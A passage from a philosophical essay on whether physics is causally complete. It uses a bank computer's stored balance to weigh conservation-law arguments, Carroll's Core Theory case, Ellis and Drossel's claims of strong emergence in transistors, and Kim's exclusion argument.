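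On Papineau's account, physiology did the most to discredit vital and mental forces. Researchers studied nerve cells and the chemistry inside cells in detail and found nothing that required a force unique to living things. By the middle of the twentieth century, most scientists had stopped believing in such forces. The argument is inductive. The physical effects studied so far have turned out to have physical causes, so probably all physical effects do.

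The implications for a computer are less clear. Physiologists were looking for forces peculiar to life or mind, and nobody expects to find those in a bank's memory chips. Papineau distinguishes several meanings of "physical", including "neither mental nor biological" and "microscopic", and only the microscopic version of completeness would rule out a bank balance with causal powers of its own. Papineau calls this version plausible, but physiologists didn't set out to test it. Memory chips may be better evidence, because a manufacturer specifies their voltages and timing without knowing whether a customer will use 01111000 for a balance of 120 or for the letter x. If the electrons in the cells responded to what the bits stood for, beyond any effect of the surrounding circuits, the specifications would presumably fail for some customers.

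Vicente (2006), in *On the Causal Completeness of Physics*, notes that belief in completeness has come and gone. Epicurus's followers held it about atoms and Leibniz about matter, and people who held it have tended to believe in conserved quantities too. Vicente thinks the inductive record might now be good enough to support completeness without appeal to conserved quantities. But the philosopher Nancy Cartwright thinks the record gives us reason to believe the laws of physics only in tightly controlled set-ups, and not for a dollar bill falling from a window, because no one can predict where it will land. A sealed chip with a regulated power supply seems to be a tightly controlled set-up of this kind, so Cartwright's doubt is less pressing for the bank's computer than for the falling bill.

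### What the conservation laws leave open

The philosopher Gibb (2010), in *Causal Closure Principles and the Laws of Conservation of Energy and Momentum*, objected that even if there were no non-physical energy, the conservation laws would not establish completeness without at least two further premises about causes. *Physical Determinability* (Gibb 2015) sets out the whole argument.

| Premise | What it rules out |
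|---|---|
| Every physical system conserves energy and momentum, or belongs to a larger system that does | Energy that comes from nowhere |
| There is no non-physical energy | A mental store of energy that the brain can draw on |
| Nothing can redistribute energy or momentum without supplying some | An influence that steers energy but adds none |
| Something non-physical could affect a physical system only by changing the amount of energy or momentum in it, or by redistributing them | An influence that does neither |

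The philosopher C. D. Broad rejected the premise about redistribution and suggested that a mind could prompt transfers of energy without contributing any. Gibb rejects the last premise instead. In Gibb's version of dualism, mental events are "double preventers", which stop something from stopping an effect. The standard example is a fighter pilot who shoots down an enemy that would have shot down a bomber, and the bomber then destroys its target. The target would have survived without the fighter pilot, even though the pilot gave it no energy.

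Tiehen's *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses double prevention to argue that no collection of physical truths logically implies completeness. Tiehen asks us to imagine a world with the same physical events and laws as ours, but with two extra substances that are not physical. When a cue ball knocks the eight ball towards a pocket, "ectoplasm" is about to stop it, but "prevectoplasm" always stops the ectoplasm first. Without the prevectoplasm the eight ball would not have gone in, so by a counterfactual standard a non-physical substance was one of the causes.

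Anyone who thinks of causation as production can deny this, because the prevectoplasm transfers nothing to the ball. Completeness also may not fail in the imagined world, because if a law guarantees that the prevectoplasm will intervene, the collision still seems sufficient for the ball to go in. But Tiehen is right that physics doesn't logically rule out these substances. We can rule them out by adding that nothing exists beyond what the physical truths require, but that is roughly what physicalists were trying to prove.

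Pitts (2019), in *Conservation Laws and the Philosophy of Mind*, thinks philosophers on both sides have misunderstood the conservation laws, which physicists have treated as local since the late nineteenth century. If $\rho$ is the density of energy and $\mathbf{J}$ is its flow, then at every place and time

$$\frac{\partial \rho}{\partial t} + \nabla\cdot\mathbf{J} = 0.$$

The energy in a memory cell can change only if energy crosses the cell's boundary. Energy can't vanish from one cell and reappear in another, even if the total stays the same. Pitts therefore rejects the reply, found in Broad and Gibb, that a mind could redistribute energy without violating conservation.

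The conservation laws are also conditional. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that they correspond to symmetries. Energy is conserved if the laws of physics are the same at all times, and momentum is conserved if they are the same in all places. The converse also holds, so a soul that acted on one brain and not on Mars would break the symmetry, and conservation would fail in that brain. Pitts concludes that conservation everywhere very nearly implies completeness, so it's circular to assume it in an argument against souls. Evidence from steam engines can't settle the matter, because dualists never said that souls act on steam engines, so one has to examine the brain. Pitts adds that a failure of conservation there would do little harm elsewhere, because refrigerators and stars would still conserve energy, contrary to the philosopher Mario Bunge's fear that physics, chemistry,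 biology and economics would collapse.

Conservation laws do little to rule out extra forces in a computer. Suppose electrons felt an extra force that depended on how the charges in the whole machine were arranged. If the rule for this force were the same at all times and places, and a field carried the force from one charge to another, energy and momentum could still be conserved everywhere. To rule out such a force, we need to know which forces exist.

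### The Core Theory at everyday energies

Sean Carroll, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, argues that we already know all the forces that matter in everyday life. They belong to what physicists call the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity for weak gravity. It covers planets and falling apples but not black holes or the very early universe. The argument has six steps:

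1. The laws underlying everyday life take the form of an effective quantum field theory.
2. The Core Theory is such a theory, and it fits all the data at everyday energies.
3. Within this framework, there are only two ways to change it: give the known fields different dynamics, or add new fields.
4. Different dynamics that made an everyday difference would grossly violate what the framework leads us to expect, and experiments constrain them too.
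5. Experiments also show that any new fields must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.
6. So we have good reason to think that the laws underlying everyday life are completely known.

A quantum field theory describes matter and forces as fields, and treats particles as excitations of them. An effective theory is one that physicists use only below some energy, the cutoff $\Lambda$. Above it there may be unknown heavy particles, or space itself may break up into discrete pieces. None of this has to be known, because its influence at low energies shows up only in the values of a few constants and in extra terms that get smaller as $\Lambda$ gets larger. For the simplest kind of field, $\phi$, the potential energy consists of a term for the field's mass and a series of further terms,

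$$V_n = c_n\,\Lambda^{4-n}\,\phi^n \qquad (n = 3, 4, 5, \ldots).$$

Physicists expect the numbers $c_n$ to be around 1. For $n \geq 5$, a larger cutoff $\Lambda$ makes the term smaller. At energy $E$, the term in $\phi^6$ is about $(E/\Lambda)^2$ times the term in $\phi^4$. Carroll sets the cutoff at $10^{11}$ electronvolts, because accelerators have explored collisions up to that energy, and puts the energies of everyday life below $10^9$ electronvolts. An electron that crosses one volt, a typical voltage in a chip, gains one electronvolt, so $(E/\Lambda)^2$ is about $10^{-22}$.

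An effective theory comes with an estimate of the range in which it holds. Newton's law of gravity did not, so before testing it, physicists couldn't have known whether it would break down for strong gravity, high speeds or antimatter. Carroll thinks such an estimate justifies some confidence even in situations that no one has tested, provided that quantum mechanics, relativity and locality hold.

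The case against new fields uses crossing symmetry, a relation between different particle processes. Suppose an unknown particle X could push electrons. The mathematics that describes an electron and an X deflecting each other also describes an electron and a positron, its antiparticle, annihilating to produce an X and an anti-X. So if X affects electrons, physicists can try to make it in a collider.

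The Large Electron-Positron Collider at CERN tested this by measuring the decay rate of a particle called the Z boson. This rate depends on how many kinds of lighter particle the Z can decay into. The result, expressed as a number of neutrino types, was 2.9840 ± 0.0082, and physicists already knew of three. This rules out another particle with less than half the mass of the Z that interacts at least as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos hardly interact. About $10^{21}$ pass through a person in a lifetime, and roughly one hits an atom. Much heavier particles could have escaped detection, but they would be too thinly spread to matter. Experiments limit any unknown long-range force to $10^{-27}$ of the strength of electromagnetism at a distance of a micrometre.

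Carroll says that this is not a proof, that dark matter shows how much particle physics still has to explain, and that knowledge of particles doesn't help much with psychology or economics. The argument also assumes that the world is wholly physical, so it can't persuade someone who denies that. One possible loophole Carroll mentions is a force that depends on how particles are arranged, so that it acts on them in a human brain but not when the same particles form a cantaloupe. A balance would need this loophole, and Carroll doesn't know of anyone who has investigated it carefully. The main reason to doubt it is that the Core Theory is local. What a field does at a point depends only on the fields at that point and immediately around it, so an electron can't respond directly to the overall arrangement of the particles.

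### An electron in a memory cell

When a bank's computer stores a balance of 120 in binary, the 1 in the cell for 64 is some charge on a tiny capacitor. According to the Core Theory, the force on an electron there depends on the fields at its position, which come from the other charges in the cell and from nearby wires and circuits, and the equations have no term for the balance. If the balance changed the electron's motion beyond the effect of those fields, the equations would give the wrong answer inside the bank's computer, even if they gave the right one in every accelerator. David Lewis made the same point about non-physical minds, in a passage that Tiehen quotes, when he wrote that known physics would be "Not just silent, not just incomplete—wrong" if such minds moved particles.

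Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, present this as a dilemma for strong emergence. An accurate theory of how the parts behave predicts what a collection of them will do. If the predictions are right, the behaviour of the whole follows from the theory in principle, and the emergence is only weak. If the predictions are wrong, the theory of the parts is wrong too, and anyone who believes in strong emergence ought to say how its equations should change.

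They also show what a changed equation might look like. In simplified notation, the state $a_i$ of one part a short time later is

$$a_i(t+\Delta t) = F_{\text{self}}[a_i] + F_{\text{int}}[a_i, \text{neighbours}] + \sigma[a]\,F_{\text{new}}[a_i, a, b].$$

The first two terms describe what the part does by itself and how its neighbours affect it. The last term depends on the state $a$ of all the parts and on a higher-level variable $b$. The filter $\sigma[a]$ is non-zero in certain large arrangements of particles but zero when only a few interact, so accelerator experiments would miss the effect. Carroll and Parola see no reason in known physics to believe in such a term. Anyone who believes in one would have to show that it causes no runaway instabilities and violates conservation laws by no more than experiments permit.

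For strong emergence, $b$ has to be independent of the microscopic state. The stored balance isn't, because it can't differ unless something in the hardware does, as Ellis and Drossel accept. We could therefore replace $b$ with a function of $a$. Electrons would then obey a very strange law, but the complete microphysical state would still fix what they did. Carroll and Parola class this as weak emergence and call it "counterfeit downward causation". So even discovering an extra force in bank computers would show only that the Core Theory is wrong, not that physics is incomplete.

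Ellis and Drossel don't propose an extra force, and the gate voltage they appeal to comes from other charges. The remaining disagreement is about Ellis's claim that no single quantum state describes a whole machine. If that is true, the Core Theory makes no prediction for the computer as a whole, and the dilemma doesn't arise. But Ellis would then have to explain where the quantum description stops and what determines the outcome there, which is much the same demand as in the dilemma.

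### Physics without causes

Unlike the Core Theory argument, which is about laws, Papineau's thesis is about causes. Bertrand Russell argued in 1912–13 that advanced physics has no use for causes. He observed that the word "cause" never occurs in gravitational astronomy (Jovanović and Lazarević, 2025). If fundamental physics contains no causes, it's hard to see what it could mean for physics to be causally complete.

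Many philosophers now accept something like Russell's view of fundamental physics, and Tiehen gives two reasons for it. Causes normally come before their effects, but the basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time. The laws also connect an event to the whole state of a large region, and nothing in them identifies one part of that region as the cause. If we describe events purely in terms of particles, we have no more reason to say that Lee Harvey Oswald's shot caused John F. Kennedy's death in 1963 than to say that the 1993 baseball World Series did.

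The cash machine has the same problem. We would ordinarily call the charges in the machine and the customer's keystrokes the cause of the payment, but they aren't strictly sufficient for it, because a power cut could still prevent it. Only the complete physical state of everything near enough to interfere is sufficient, and hardly anyone would call that the cause.

Tiehen adds that Papineau's induction loses much of its evidence if fundamental physics contains no examples of one event causing another. Defenders of the induction could turn to thermodynamics or chemistry instead, or they could reject Russell's view. In a book reviewed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (*Causal Reasoning in Physics*), Mathias Frisch argues that causal notions are legitimate and indispensable in physics. Russell's own opinion also changed. In *Notes to Causation in Physics*, Frisch (2020) quotes Russell's 1927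 remark that "all science rests upon induction and causality".

Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Causal Stance*, develop the objection using interventionist ideas. In physics, $f = ma$ is an equation that we can rearrange however we like. They write the causal version as $a := f/m$, which adds that we can change the acceleration by changing the force, but generally not the other way round. Similarly, warming a room changes the thermometer's reading, but tampering with the reading doesn't warm the room. Physics has no symbol for this asymmetry, so Ohmura and Kuniyoshi conclude that causal closure is undefined in it. Physics requires only that physical states determine other physical states, and they think Kim confuses this requirement with causal closure. *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness* (2025) draws the same distinction.

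They also describe a model in which determinism holds but closure doesn't. A higher-level state $c$ selects an equation, and feedback adjusts the lower-level state $x$ until it satisfies that equation. The higher level acts causally on the lower, although physics describes the whole process simply as $x_{T+1} = f_c(x_T)$.

In a rough analogy with a thermostat, $x$ is the temperature of the room and $c$ is the setting on the dial. The current temperature alone doesn't determine the later temperature, but the dial is as physical as the air. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept that selecting equations involves additional physical things. Closure fails in their model because they reserve "physical", in the causal description, for the lower level. If whatever stores $c$ also counts as physical, the physical description leaves out no causes. In a computer, $c$ would be stored in the memory that holds the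 program.

Still, their distinction suggests a way to state completeness without mentioning causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a quantum version in which earlier physical circumstances fix the chances of later physical effects. Let $S$ be the complete physical state, at some earlier time, of everything that could affect the payment $E$. Then for any further fact $H$ about that time or earlier,

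$$P(E \mid S, H) = P(E \mid S).$$

If $H$ is the stored balance, the claim is trivial, since $S$ already includes the charges that realise the balance. The claim is more informative if $H$ is something that $S$ leaves out, such as whether a customer ever paid in the 120, which happened at the bank but not in the training room.

Laws can limit what happens without mentioning causes. *Without microphysical causation, just anything cannot begin to exist just anywhere* (2025) gives the example of electric charge. Because charge is conserved, a region can't take in zero net charge and give out some. So a memory cell can't lose its charge unless the charge goes somewhere, whether or not we say that anything caused it to leave. Tiehen's billiard example also doesn't refute the restated thesis, because the imagined world has exactly the same physical laws and events as ours.

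The disadvantage is that the restated thesis is no longer directly about causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Physics*, an account of causation is compatible with completeness if the facts that make causal claims true are physical or supervene on physical facts. This leaves open whether the balance is a cause. If it is a cause because the machine would not have paid out from a balance of 50, the physical state and the laws could make that conditional true.

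### What completeness does not claim

Completeness doesn't imply that everything is physical. As Papineau points out, it places no restriction on things that have no physical effects, which may include numbers and moral facts. Nor does it imply strong closure. Vicente thinks physics couldn't establish strong closure, because physics by itself can't show that the effects it explains have no second cause. We usually dismiss that possibility for the sake of simplicity.

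Completeness could also be true even if the Core Theory were badly wrong, and it doesn't make higher levels an illusion. Carroll and Parola call higher-level structures "real" because, remarkably, we can discard almost all the information about a system's particles and still predict what it will do. For example, an eight-bit balance, the request and the limit are enough to predict whether the cash machine will pay. Completeness doesn't require anyone to be able to derive a transistor's behavior from the equations for its electrons, which Ellis and Drossel say is impossible.

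## Can a transistor's behaviour be derived from microphysics?

Ellis and Drossel say that a transistor's behaviour can't be derived from microphysics. They start with a Hamiltonian for ions and electrons, work towards a switch that conducts above a threshold voltage, and find that physicists have to change the model at every stage. In their view, the resulting models fit the experiments and build on one another, but nobody has derived them from the original Hamiltonian.

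The starting Hamiltonian is

$$H = T_i + T_e + V_{ii} + V_{ee} + V_{ei}.$$

Here $T$ stands for kinetic energy and $V$ for electrical energy, with $i$ for ions and $e$ for electrons. Nobody can solve the Schrödinger equation with these terms directly for a solid, so physicists simplify it. With ten grid points for each coordinate, a table of the wave function for just 30 electrons would need $10^{90}$ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

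| Stage | What physicists do | What Ellis and Drossel say this adds |
|---|---|---|
| Born-Oppenheimer approximation | Assume that the electrons are always in equilibrium with the ions' positions, and split the wave function into an electron part and an ion part | Ions with definite places, as in classical physics, and no entanglement between ions and electrons |
| Band structure | Drop $V_{ee}$ and solve for one electron at a time in a repeating lattice, which gives bands of allowed energies | Electrons that ignore one another |
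| Phonons | Treat the ions as if springs held them near their resting places, then quantise the vibrations. The quanta are called phonons | A classical model, quantised by hand |
| Conduction | Use the Boltzmann equation, which tracks the electrons' positions and velocities and how often they collide | Localised electrons and random collisions |
| Depletion region, a layer with few mobile charges | Balance charges and fields by classical electrostatics | The transistor's structure, impurities, gate voltage and temperature |

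Ellis and Drossel quote the physicist Anthony Leggett, who later shared a Nobel Prize for work on superconductors and superfluids. Leggett wrote in 1992 that derivations of this kind are "almost all bogus", and that the theory of bulk matter can't be derived from microscopic physics even in principle. One of his examples was Ohm's law, that current is proportional to voltage. He said nobody had come close to deriving it without extra assumptions that they would hardly have thought of unless they already knew the answer. Physicists can seldom justify these assumptions, and a "proof" of Ohm's law may also cover superconductors, which don't obey it.

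Knowing the answer in advance doesn't seem to be a serious flaw. It takes a while to find the factors of 8,051, but anyone who hears that they are 83 and 97 can check the multiplication. Unjustified assumptions are a bigger problem, and some stages in the table are better justified than others. The Born-Oppenheimer approximation relies on ions being much heavier than electrons. A silicon nucleus is about 51,000 times as heavy as an electron, and both masses appear in the starting Hamiltonian. Dropping $V_{ee}$ has no such justification, because electrons repel each other strongly.

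Even if Leggett is right about derivations, the particles could still determine the current. In *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, Adlam (2024) separates two claims. Methodological reductionism is the view that deriving large-scale behaviour from small-scale behaviour is the best way to study a system. Ontological reductionism is the view that everything at large scales supervenes on what happens at smaller scales. Adlam points out that supervenience could hold even if the assumptions needed for a derivation were too complex for human scientists to formulate. (Adlam doubts that ontological reductionism is always true, but for reasons to do with quantum field theory rather than transistors.) Leggett's evidence is about what physicists have managed to derive. The false proof of Ohm's law shows that one of its assumptions fails for superconductors, but the particles in a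 superconductor may still fix its resistance.

### The argument from broken symmetry

In *Emergence in Solid State Physics and Biology*, Ellis argues from symmetry that more computing power would not solve the problem. The starting Hamiltonian stays the same if we shift every particle by the same distance, but a crystal lattice does not, because a shift of half the spacing between ions puts ions where there were gaps.

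Let $m$ be the microscopic theory, $S$ a shift, and $C$ a coarse-graining that turns $m$ into a large-scale theory $M$. Suppose that shifting leaves $m$ unchanged, and that we can shift and coarse-grain in either order with the same result. Then

$$S(M) = S(C(m)) = C(S(m)) = C(m) = M.$$

The large-scale theory must therefore have the same symmetry, but a theory of electrons in a crystal doesn't. Ellis says physicists get the right answer only by replacing $m$ with a modified theory $m'$, which includes the lattice or its phonons. He adds that they know what to include only because they already know about the crystal, and concludes that microphysics is causally incomplete. The argument doesn't apply to a coarse-graining that breaks the symmetry, but Ellis says this would also bring in information from the higher level.

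The algebra is correct, but $m$ stands for the laws, which predict nothing without a starting state. In a crystal, that state includes the positions of the ions. Putting them into $V_{ei}$ gives the uneven potential that an electron in the lattice moves through. Ellis says that no microscopic variable could represent what breaks the symmetry, because all the variables in $m$ respect it. But an ion's position is a microscopic variable, and it changes when we shift the crystal, even though the Hamiltonian as a whole does not.

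Ellis also accepts that the crystal forms because its particles settle into a low-energy state under the microscopic laws, and he calls this weak emergence. So the laws and an earlier state account for the lattice, and the laws and the lattice account for how the electrons move. It's hard to see what else is needed.

Quantum mechanics complicates this reply. Ellis and Drossel are right that the lowest-energy state of the full Hamiltonian does not put the lattice in any one place. An isolated crystal in that state would be spread evenly over all possible positions. But its ions would still be regularly spaced, and its conductivity depends on that spacing, not on where the crystal is. A crystal that starts in one place also stays there. If we know the position of an isolated gram of silicon to within $10^{-11}$ metres, about a twentieth of the distance between neighbouring atoms, that uncertainty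 will take about 60 years to grow by 40 per cent under the Schrödinger equation. The equation does not explain how the crystal came to have a single position.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Ellis adopts the philosopher David Chalmers's definition, on which a phenomenon is strongly emergent if truths about it cannot be deduced, even in principle, from lower-level truths. Ellis then counts emergence as strong whenever the deduction needs concepts that come from the higher level. Needing the concept of a crystal to derive a transistor's behaviour may be enough for strong emergence by that standard, but it isn't enough if strong emergence means that the lower-level state and laws don't fix what happens. McKenzie (2025), in *Emergence*, avoids the issue by defining an emergent property as one that the parts do not have, and says that nobody has established whether irreducibility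 is necessary or sufficient for this. In McKenzie's sense, a transistor's ability to switch is emergent even if it can be derived from microphysics.

### The dispute over effective field theory

Nuclear physicists use effective theories of protons, neutrons and pions because calculating nuclei from quarks and gluons is usually too hard. The nuclear physicists Thomas Luu and Ulf-G. Meißner discuss such theories in *On the Topic of Emergence from an Effective Field Theory Perspective* (2019). They explain that the symmetries of the underlying theory limit which terms an effective theory can contain. The coefficients of those terms come either from the underlying theory or from experiments. They conclude that whatever the effective theory predicts can in principle be deduced from the level below, so the emergence is weak.

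One of their examples shows that a theory can be useful long before anyone can derive it from a more fundamental one. In the 1930s Enrico Fermi described radioactive beta decay as four particles meeting at a point. His theory worked very well at low energies but broke down at around 100 billion electronvolts. Physicists now know that a heavy particle, the W boson, carries the interaction, and that at low energies its effect is almost the same as that of the point interaction Fermi described.

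Ellis objected that effective field theories like Luu and Meißner's cannot deal with solids, because they do not allow for symmetry breaking. In *Misconceptions on Effective Field Theories and spontaneous symmetry breaking* (2020), Luu and Meißner say this is arguably his "most egregious error". Pions result from a broken symmetry, and the effective theory of pions reproduces it. Phonons arise in a similar way when a crystal breaks the symmetry of empty space. One can add electrons to a theory of phonons, and its lowest-order terms then contain the Born-Oppenheimer approximation. Luu and Meißner say the theory's constants could in principle come from quantum electrodynamics "with appropriate boundary conditions".

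Those boundary conditions presumably have to specify which crystal it is, so Ellis is right that the laws don't supply everything, but the missing information is about the physical state. Ellis also cites Steven Weinberg's derivation of superconductivity, which requires the position of the Fermi surface, the boundary between the momenta of filled and empty electron states. Ellis says only the large-scale theory can give this position. That seems too strong, because physicists routinely calculate Fermi surfaces for ordinary metals from the lattice and the number of electrons.

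Luu and Meißner had challenged believers in strong emergence to make a testable prediction. Ellis predicted that neither they nor their colleagues in nuclear and particle physics would derive superconductivity, especially the high-temperature kind, strictly from the bottom up. Luu and Meißner replied that they had not done so and didn't expect to, but that this would not confirm strong emergence. I don't think the failure would be strong evidence for it either, because the difficulty of the calculations is another likely explanation.

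A nucleus gave them a precedent. The Hoyle state of carbon-12, without which stars would make very little carbon, defeated such calculations until 2011.

They also ask what Ellis would say about neutron stars. Ellis stresses that semiconductors exist only because people design and manufacture them. But neutrons in the crust of a neutron star form a superfluid without human involvement, by a mechanism analogous to the one in laboratory materials. If only the laboratory version is strongly emergent, human beings seem to have a very special place in physics.

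### Simulating a transistor atom by atom

Engineers have found ways to skip some of the stages in Ellis and Drossel's list. Much of this work comes from ETH Zurich and combines two methods. Density functional theory calculates the electrons' lowest-energy state from their density instead of their full wave function. The non-equilibrium Green's function method then calculates how electrons enter a device at one contact, scatter inside it and leave at the other.

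*A Data-Centric Approach to Extreme-Scale Ab initio Dissipative Quantum Transport Simulations* (Ziogas, Ben-Nun and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation of a slice of a transistor with more than 10,000 atoms, about ten times the previous limit for this kind of calculation. The work, which won the Gordon Bell Prize for supercomputing, was meant to find out where a transistor's heat comes from (HPCwire, *How the Gordon Bell Prize Winners Used Summit to Illuminate Transistors*, 2019). The program calculates the electric current, the flow of energy and the temperature at each place. In the simulation, the crystal heated up sharply near the contact where electrons leave. The program uses the forces between atoms to calculate how electrons scatter off phonons, instead of using the Boltzmann equation with collision rates put in by hand. Ziogas and colleagues say that density functional theory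 can handle any material "without the need for empirical parameters".

Density functional theory underestimates the band gap, the energy that an electron needs to become mobile, by a factor of up to two in common semiconductors. Vetsch, Maeder and colleagues (2025), in *Ab-initio Quantum Transport with the GW Approximation*, therefore added a better treatment of the repulsion between electrons, the term that the band-structure stage drops. The GW approximation calculates how each electron interacts with the others, including how they rearrange around it. They simulated a silicon ribbon 1.5 nanometres thick and 5 nanometres wide, similar to one in a transistor that Intel had recently made. Their fastest run covered 42,240 atoms on 37,600 graphics processors, and their largest device had 84,480 atoms. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer simulates next generation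 transistors at exascale* (2025), the work was roughly ten times larger in scale than earlier simulations of interacting electrons.

Most of the evidence that the calculations agree with measurement is about materials. Vetsch and colleagues report that GW calculations match experiments very well on how materials absorb light and on the energies of defects. For the transistor ribbon, they list the simulation's size and speed as achievements, but not agreement with a measured current. But they want to predict the performance of devices that nobody has built, and if those predictions succeed, Leggett's complaint about knowing the answer in advance won't apply to them.

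Russo (2025), writing for the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, says that the program captured the interactions between electrons in a full nanoribbon transistor. *Acceleration of Atomistic NEGF* (2026) claims less for a ribbon of 25,344 atoms. Including the interactions made the band gap slightly larger, as expected, but it also made the calculation too computationally demanding to extend to a working transistor. Extending it would have meant recalculating the electrons and the electric potential in turn until the two agreed, which is how one finds out whether a given gate voltage opens the channel. The most detailed simulation of this ribbon therefore did not include switching.

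All these simulations still need someone to specify inputs. Some inputs are facts about the physical state, such as the shape of the device, the atoms in it, any impurities and the voltages. A complete microphysical description would include these. Other inputs simplify the calculation to make it manageable. For example, Vetsch and colleagues built the ribbon by repeating one small cell and ignored interactions between electrons beyond 0.75 nanometres. Such shortcuts may make the calculation inaccurate, but they don't affect how the electrons behave.

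The simulations also assume that the contacts at each end are in thermal equilibrium, so a temperature and a voltage represent a vast number of particles outside the simulated region. Most physicists regard this as another convenient simplification, but Ellis and Drossel think that heat changes the physics.

The simulations weaken but don't refute the claim that people can't derive a transistor's behaviour. They replace several steps that Ellis and Drossel say physicists add by hand, but they don't start from $H$ alone, and they model only one of the billions of channels a chip may contain. They are only indirect evidence about what the physical state determines. If the electrons in a transistor broke the microscopic laws, accurate simulations would eventually disagree with measured currents.

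### Heat baths and the collapse of the wave function

Ellis has considered the objection that the positions and momenta of all the particles, together with the forces between them, fix everything that happens. The astronomer Martin Rees put a version of it to him, suggesting that one could trace an embryo's development back atom by atom, like a film running backwards. Ellis replied that one could trace the microscopic events, but that this would show what happened and not why. This reply concerns explanation, whereas his other reply, that quantum events are random, concerns whether the particles' state fixes what happens. Drossel and Ellis propose a specific source for that randomness.

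Suppose an electron in a transistor scatters off a vibrating ion and may go left or right. The Schrödinger equation gives a superposition of both outcomes, each entangled with a different state of the crystal. Yet a detector registers the electron in only one place. On the usual account of decoherence, interaction with the surroundings makes it practically impossible to detect interference between the two outcomes, although the total quantum state still contains both.

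In *Contextual Wavefunction Collapse* (2018), Drossel and Ellis say that this doesn't solve the problem. They propose that a heat bath, such as the warm crystal around the electron, follows unitary evolution only over limited lengths and times. In their account, particles that interact with the heat bath actually become localised, and their motion becomes random. The collapse is "contextual" because the arrangement of the apparatus determines which events are possible. Drossel and Ellis also argue that any theory of the whole process must include some classical physics.

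If they are right, every collision in a transistor may be a random event, and the Boltzmann equation may describe conduction better than the Schrödinger equation that physicists try to derive it from. A strict derivation from the starting Hamiltonian would then be impossible because the electrons would not evolve unitarily under that Hamiltonian.

If the positions and motions of nearby atoms fix an electron's chances of going left, physicists would have to replace the Schrödinger equation with a law that includes chance, but physics could still be complete. Microphysics would be incomplete if two chips were microphysically identical but their classical surroundings gave an electron different chances of going left.

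Such a difference is hard to reconcile with synchronic supervenience, since the temperature of a crystal and the shape of an apparatus seem to depend entirely on their atoms. Drossel and Ellis could reply that a heat bath has no complete quantum state for its temperature to supervene on. In that case the full physical description would consist of many local wave functions and some classical quantities. Microphysics alone would be incomplete, but physics as a whole might not be, because temperatures and pointer positions are physical too. On either version, an account balance would have no causal role of its own unless the chances also depended on what the bits stood for.

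The proposal is hard to test because decoherence and real collapse both make interference disappear. Experimenters would need an object that contains a heat bath but exchanges almost nothing with its surroundings. They could send it along two paths at once, bring the paths together and look for interference. Unitary quantum mechanics predicts that the interference will survive, apart from losses due to known disturbances. If the object's own heat causes collapse, the interference should be weaker than this, presumably more so for larger and warmer objects. In 1999 physicists in Vienna saw interference with molecules of 60 carbon atoms that had come out of an oven at over 600 °C. But 60 atoms may be too few to count as a heat bath, so a decisive test needs a definite prediction of the size, temperature and time at which unitary evolution stops. An ordinary transistor would be unsuitable for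 the test, because its electrons are in constant contact with so much warm matter that both accounts should predict almost the same current.

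## The exclusion argument: does the balance have causal work left to do?

Suppose microphysics does fix what the bank's computer will do, or at least the chances of each outcome. The balance could still be a cause of the payment if an event can have both a sufficient physical cause and a higher-level one. Kim's exclusion argument is meant to show that events hardly ever have both. Kim directs it against non-reductive physicalism, but his *Making Sense of Emergence* (1999) classes emergentism as a version of that doctrine.

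The argument has two stages, which Nolan (2023), in *Efficient Explanations*, sets out step by step. Kim first argues that one mental state can cause another only by causing the physical state that realises it. The same seems true of balances. After the payment the balance is 40, or 00101000, and nothing can turn 120 into 40 without emptying the cells for 64 and 16. So if the old balance causes the new one, it does so by changing charges. The second stage, applied to the payment, goes like this:

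1. The stored balance of 120 causes the payment.
2. The balance is distinct from its realiser, the charges in the eight cells.
3. Given the rest of the hardware and the customer's request, the realiser is sufficient to cause the payment.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause at some time, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at that time, except in genuine cases of overdetermination.
5. Payments are not systematically overdetermined.
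6. So the balance does not cause the payment.

The last step contradicts the first, so we have to give up at least one step. Kim would give up step 2. Mendola (2022), in *Property Identity and the Supervenience Argument*, states the argument's conclusion for minds: if physicalism is true, mental properties have effects only when they are identical to physical properties.

Completeness supplies at most part of step 3. Yesterday's deposit could satisfy completeness, but Kim needs a sufficient physical cause at the moment the balance is supposed to act. That cause also has to be the balance's realiser and not some other physical state. Nolan complains that Kim hasn't shown this. If anger makes someone punch a wall, the bodily state that underlies the anger might be idle. It is hard to believe that a computer's memory cells are idle in this way, because engineers can trace the signal from them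 to the motor.

Step 2 rests on multiple realisability, and steps 4 and 5 are philosophical claims about causation that no physical law implies. Someone can therefore accept everything physicists say about the machine and still reject the conclusion.

### Identifying the balance with its realiser

If today's balance is identical to today's charges, there is only one cause and so no competition. Whether this reply works depends on what an event is. For Kim, an event is an object's having a property at a time. On this view, the memory's holding 120 is the same event as its holding those charges only if "holds 120" and "holds those charges" are the same property. They aren't, because magnetised material can hold 120 without those charges.

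Donald Davidson counted events more coarsely, so that a single event can have both properties. We can still ask which of those properties matter to the event's effects. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, borrows an example from Fred Dretske, in which a singer breaks a glass by shrieking "Peace and quiet". The pitch and loudness of the sound break the glass, and the meaning of the words plays no part. Someone who identifies the balance with the charges has to explain why being 120 is more like the loudness than like the meaning.

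*The Causal Efficacy of High-Level Properties*, a chapter of *The Material Mind*, offers a test for whether a property is causally efficacious. One event must cause the other by passing on some conserved quantity, such as energy, and a law, which can have exceptions, must connect the relevant property of the cause with that of the effect. By this test, a red billiard ball moves a white one because of its momentum, not its colour.

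The balance may count as a cause, because balances that cover the request reliably lead to payments. But that regularity holds only because a programmer wrote it into the machine, and the bank could reverse it, so it isn't clear that the regularity is the kind of law that causation requires.

### Reducing the balance to its role

Kim's own solution for many mental properties is functional reduction. We define a property by its typical causes and effects, find the physical state that has those causes and effects in a given system, and explain how it does so. A bank balance is unusually well suited to this. Deposits raise it, withdrawals lower it, and the machine pays only if it covers the request. In this computer, charges in memory cells do all of that, and circuit diagrams show how. (Kim thought that the felt quality of pain could not be reduced in this way, but nobody thinks a balance feels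 like anything.)

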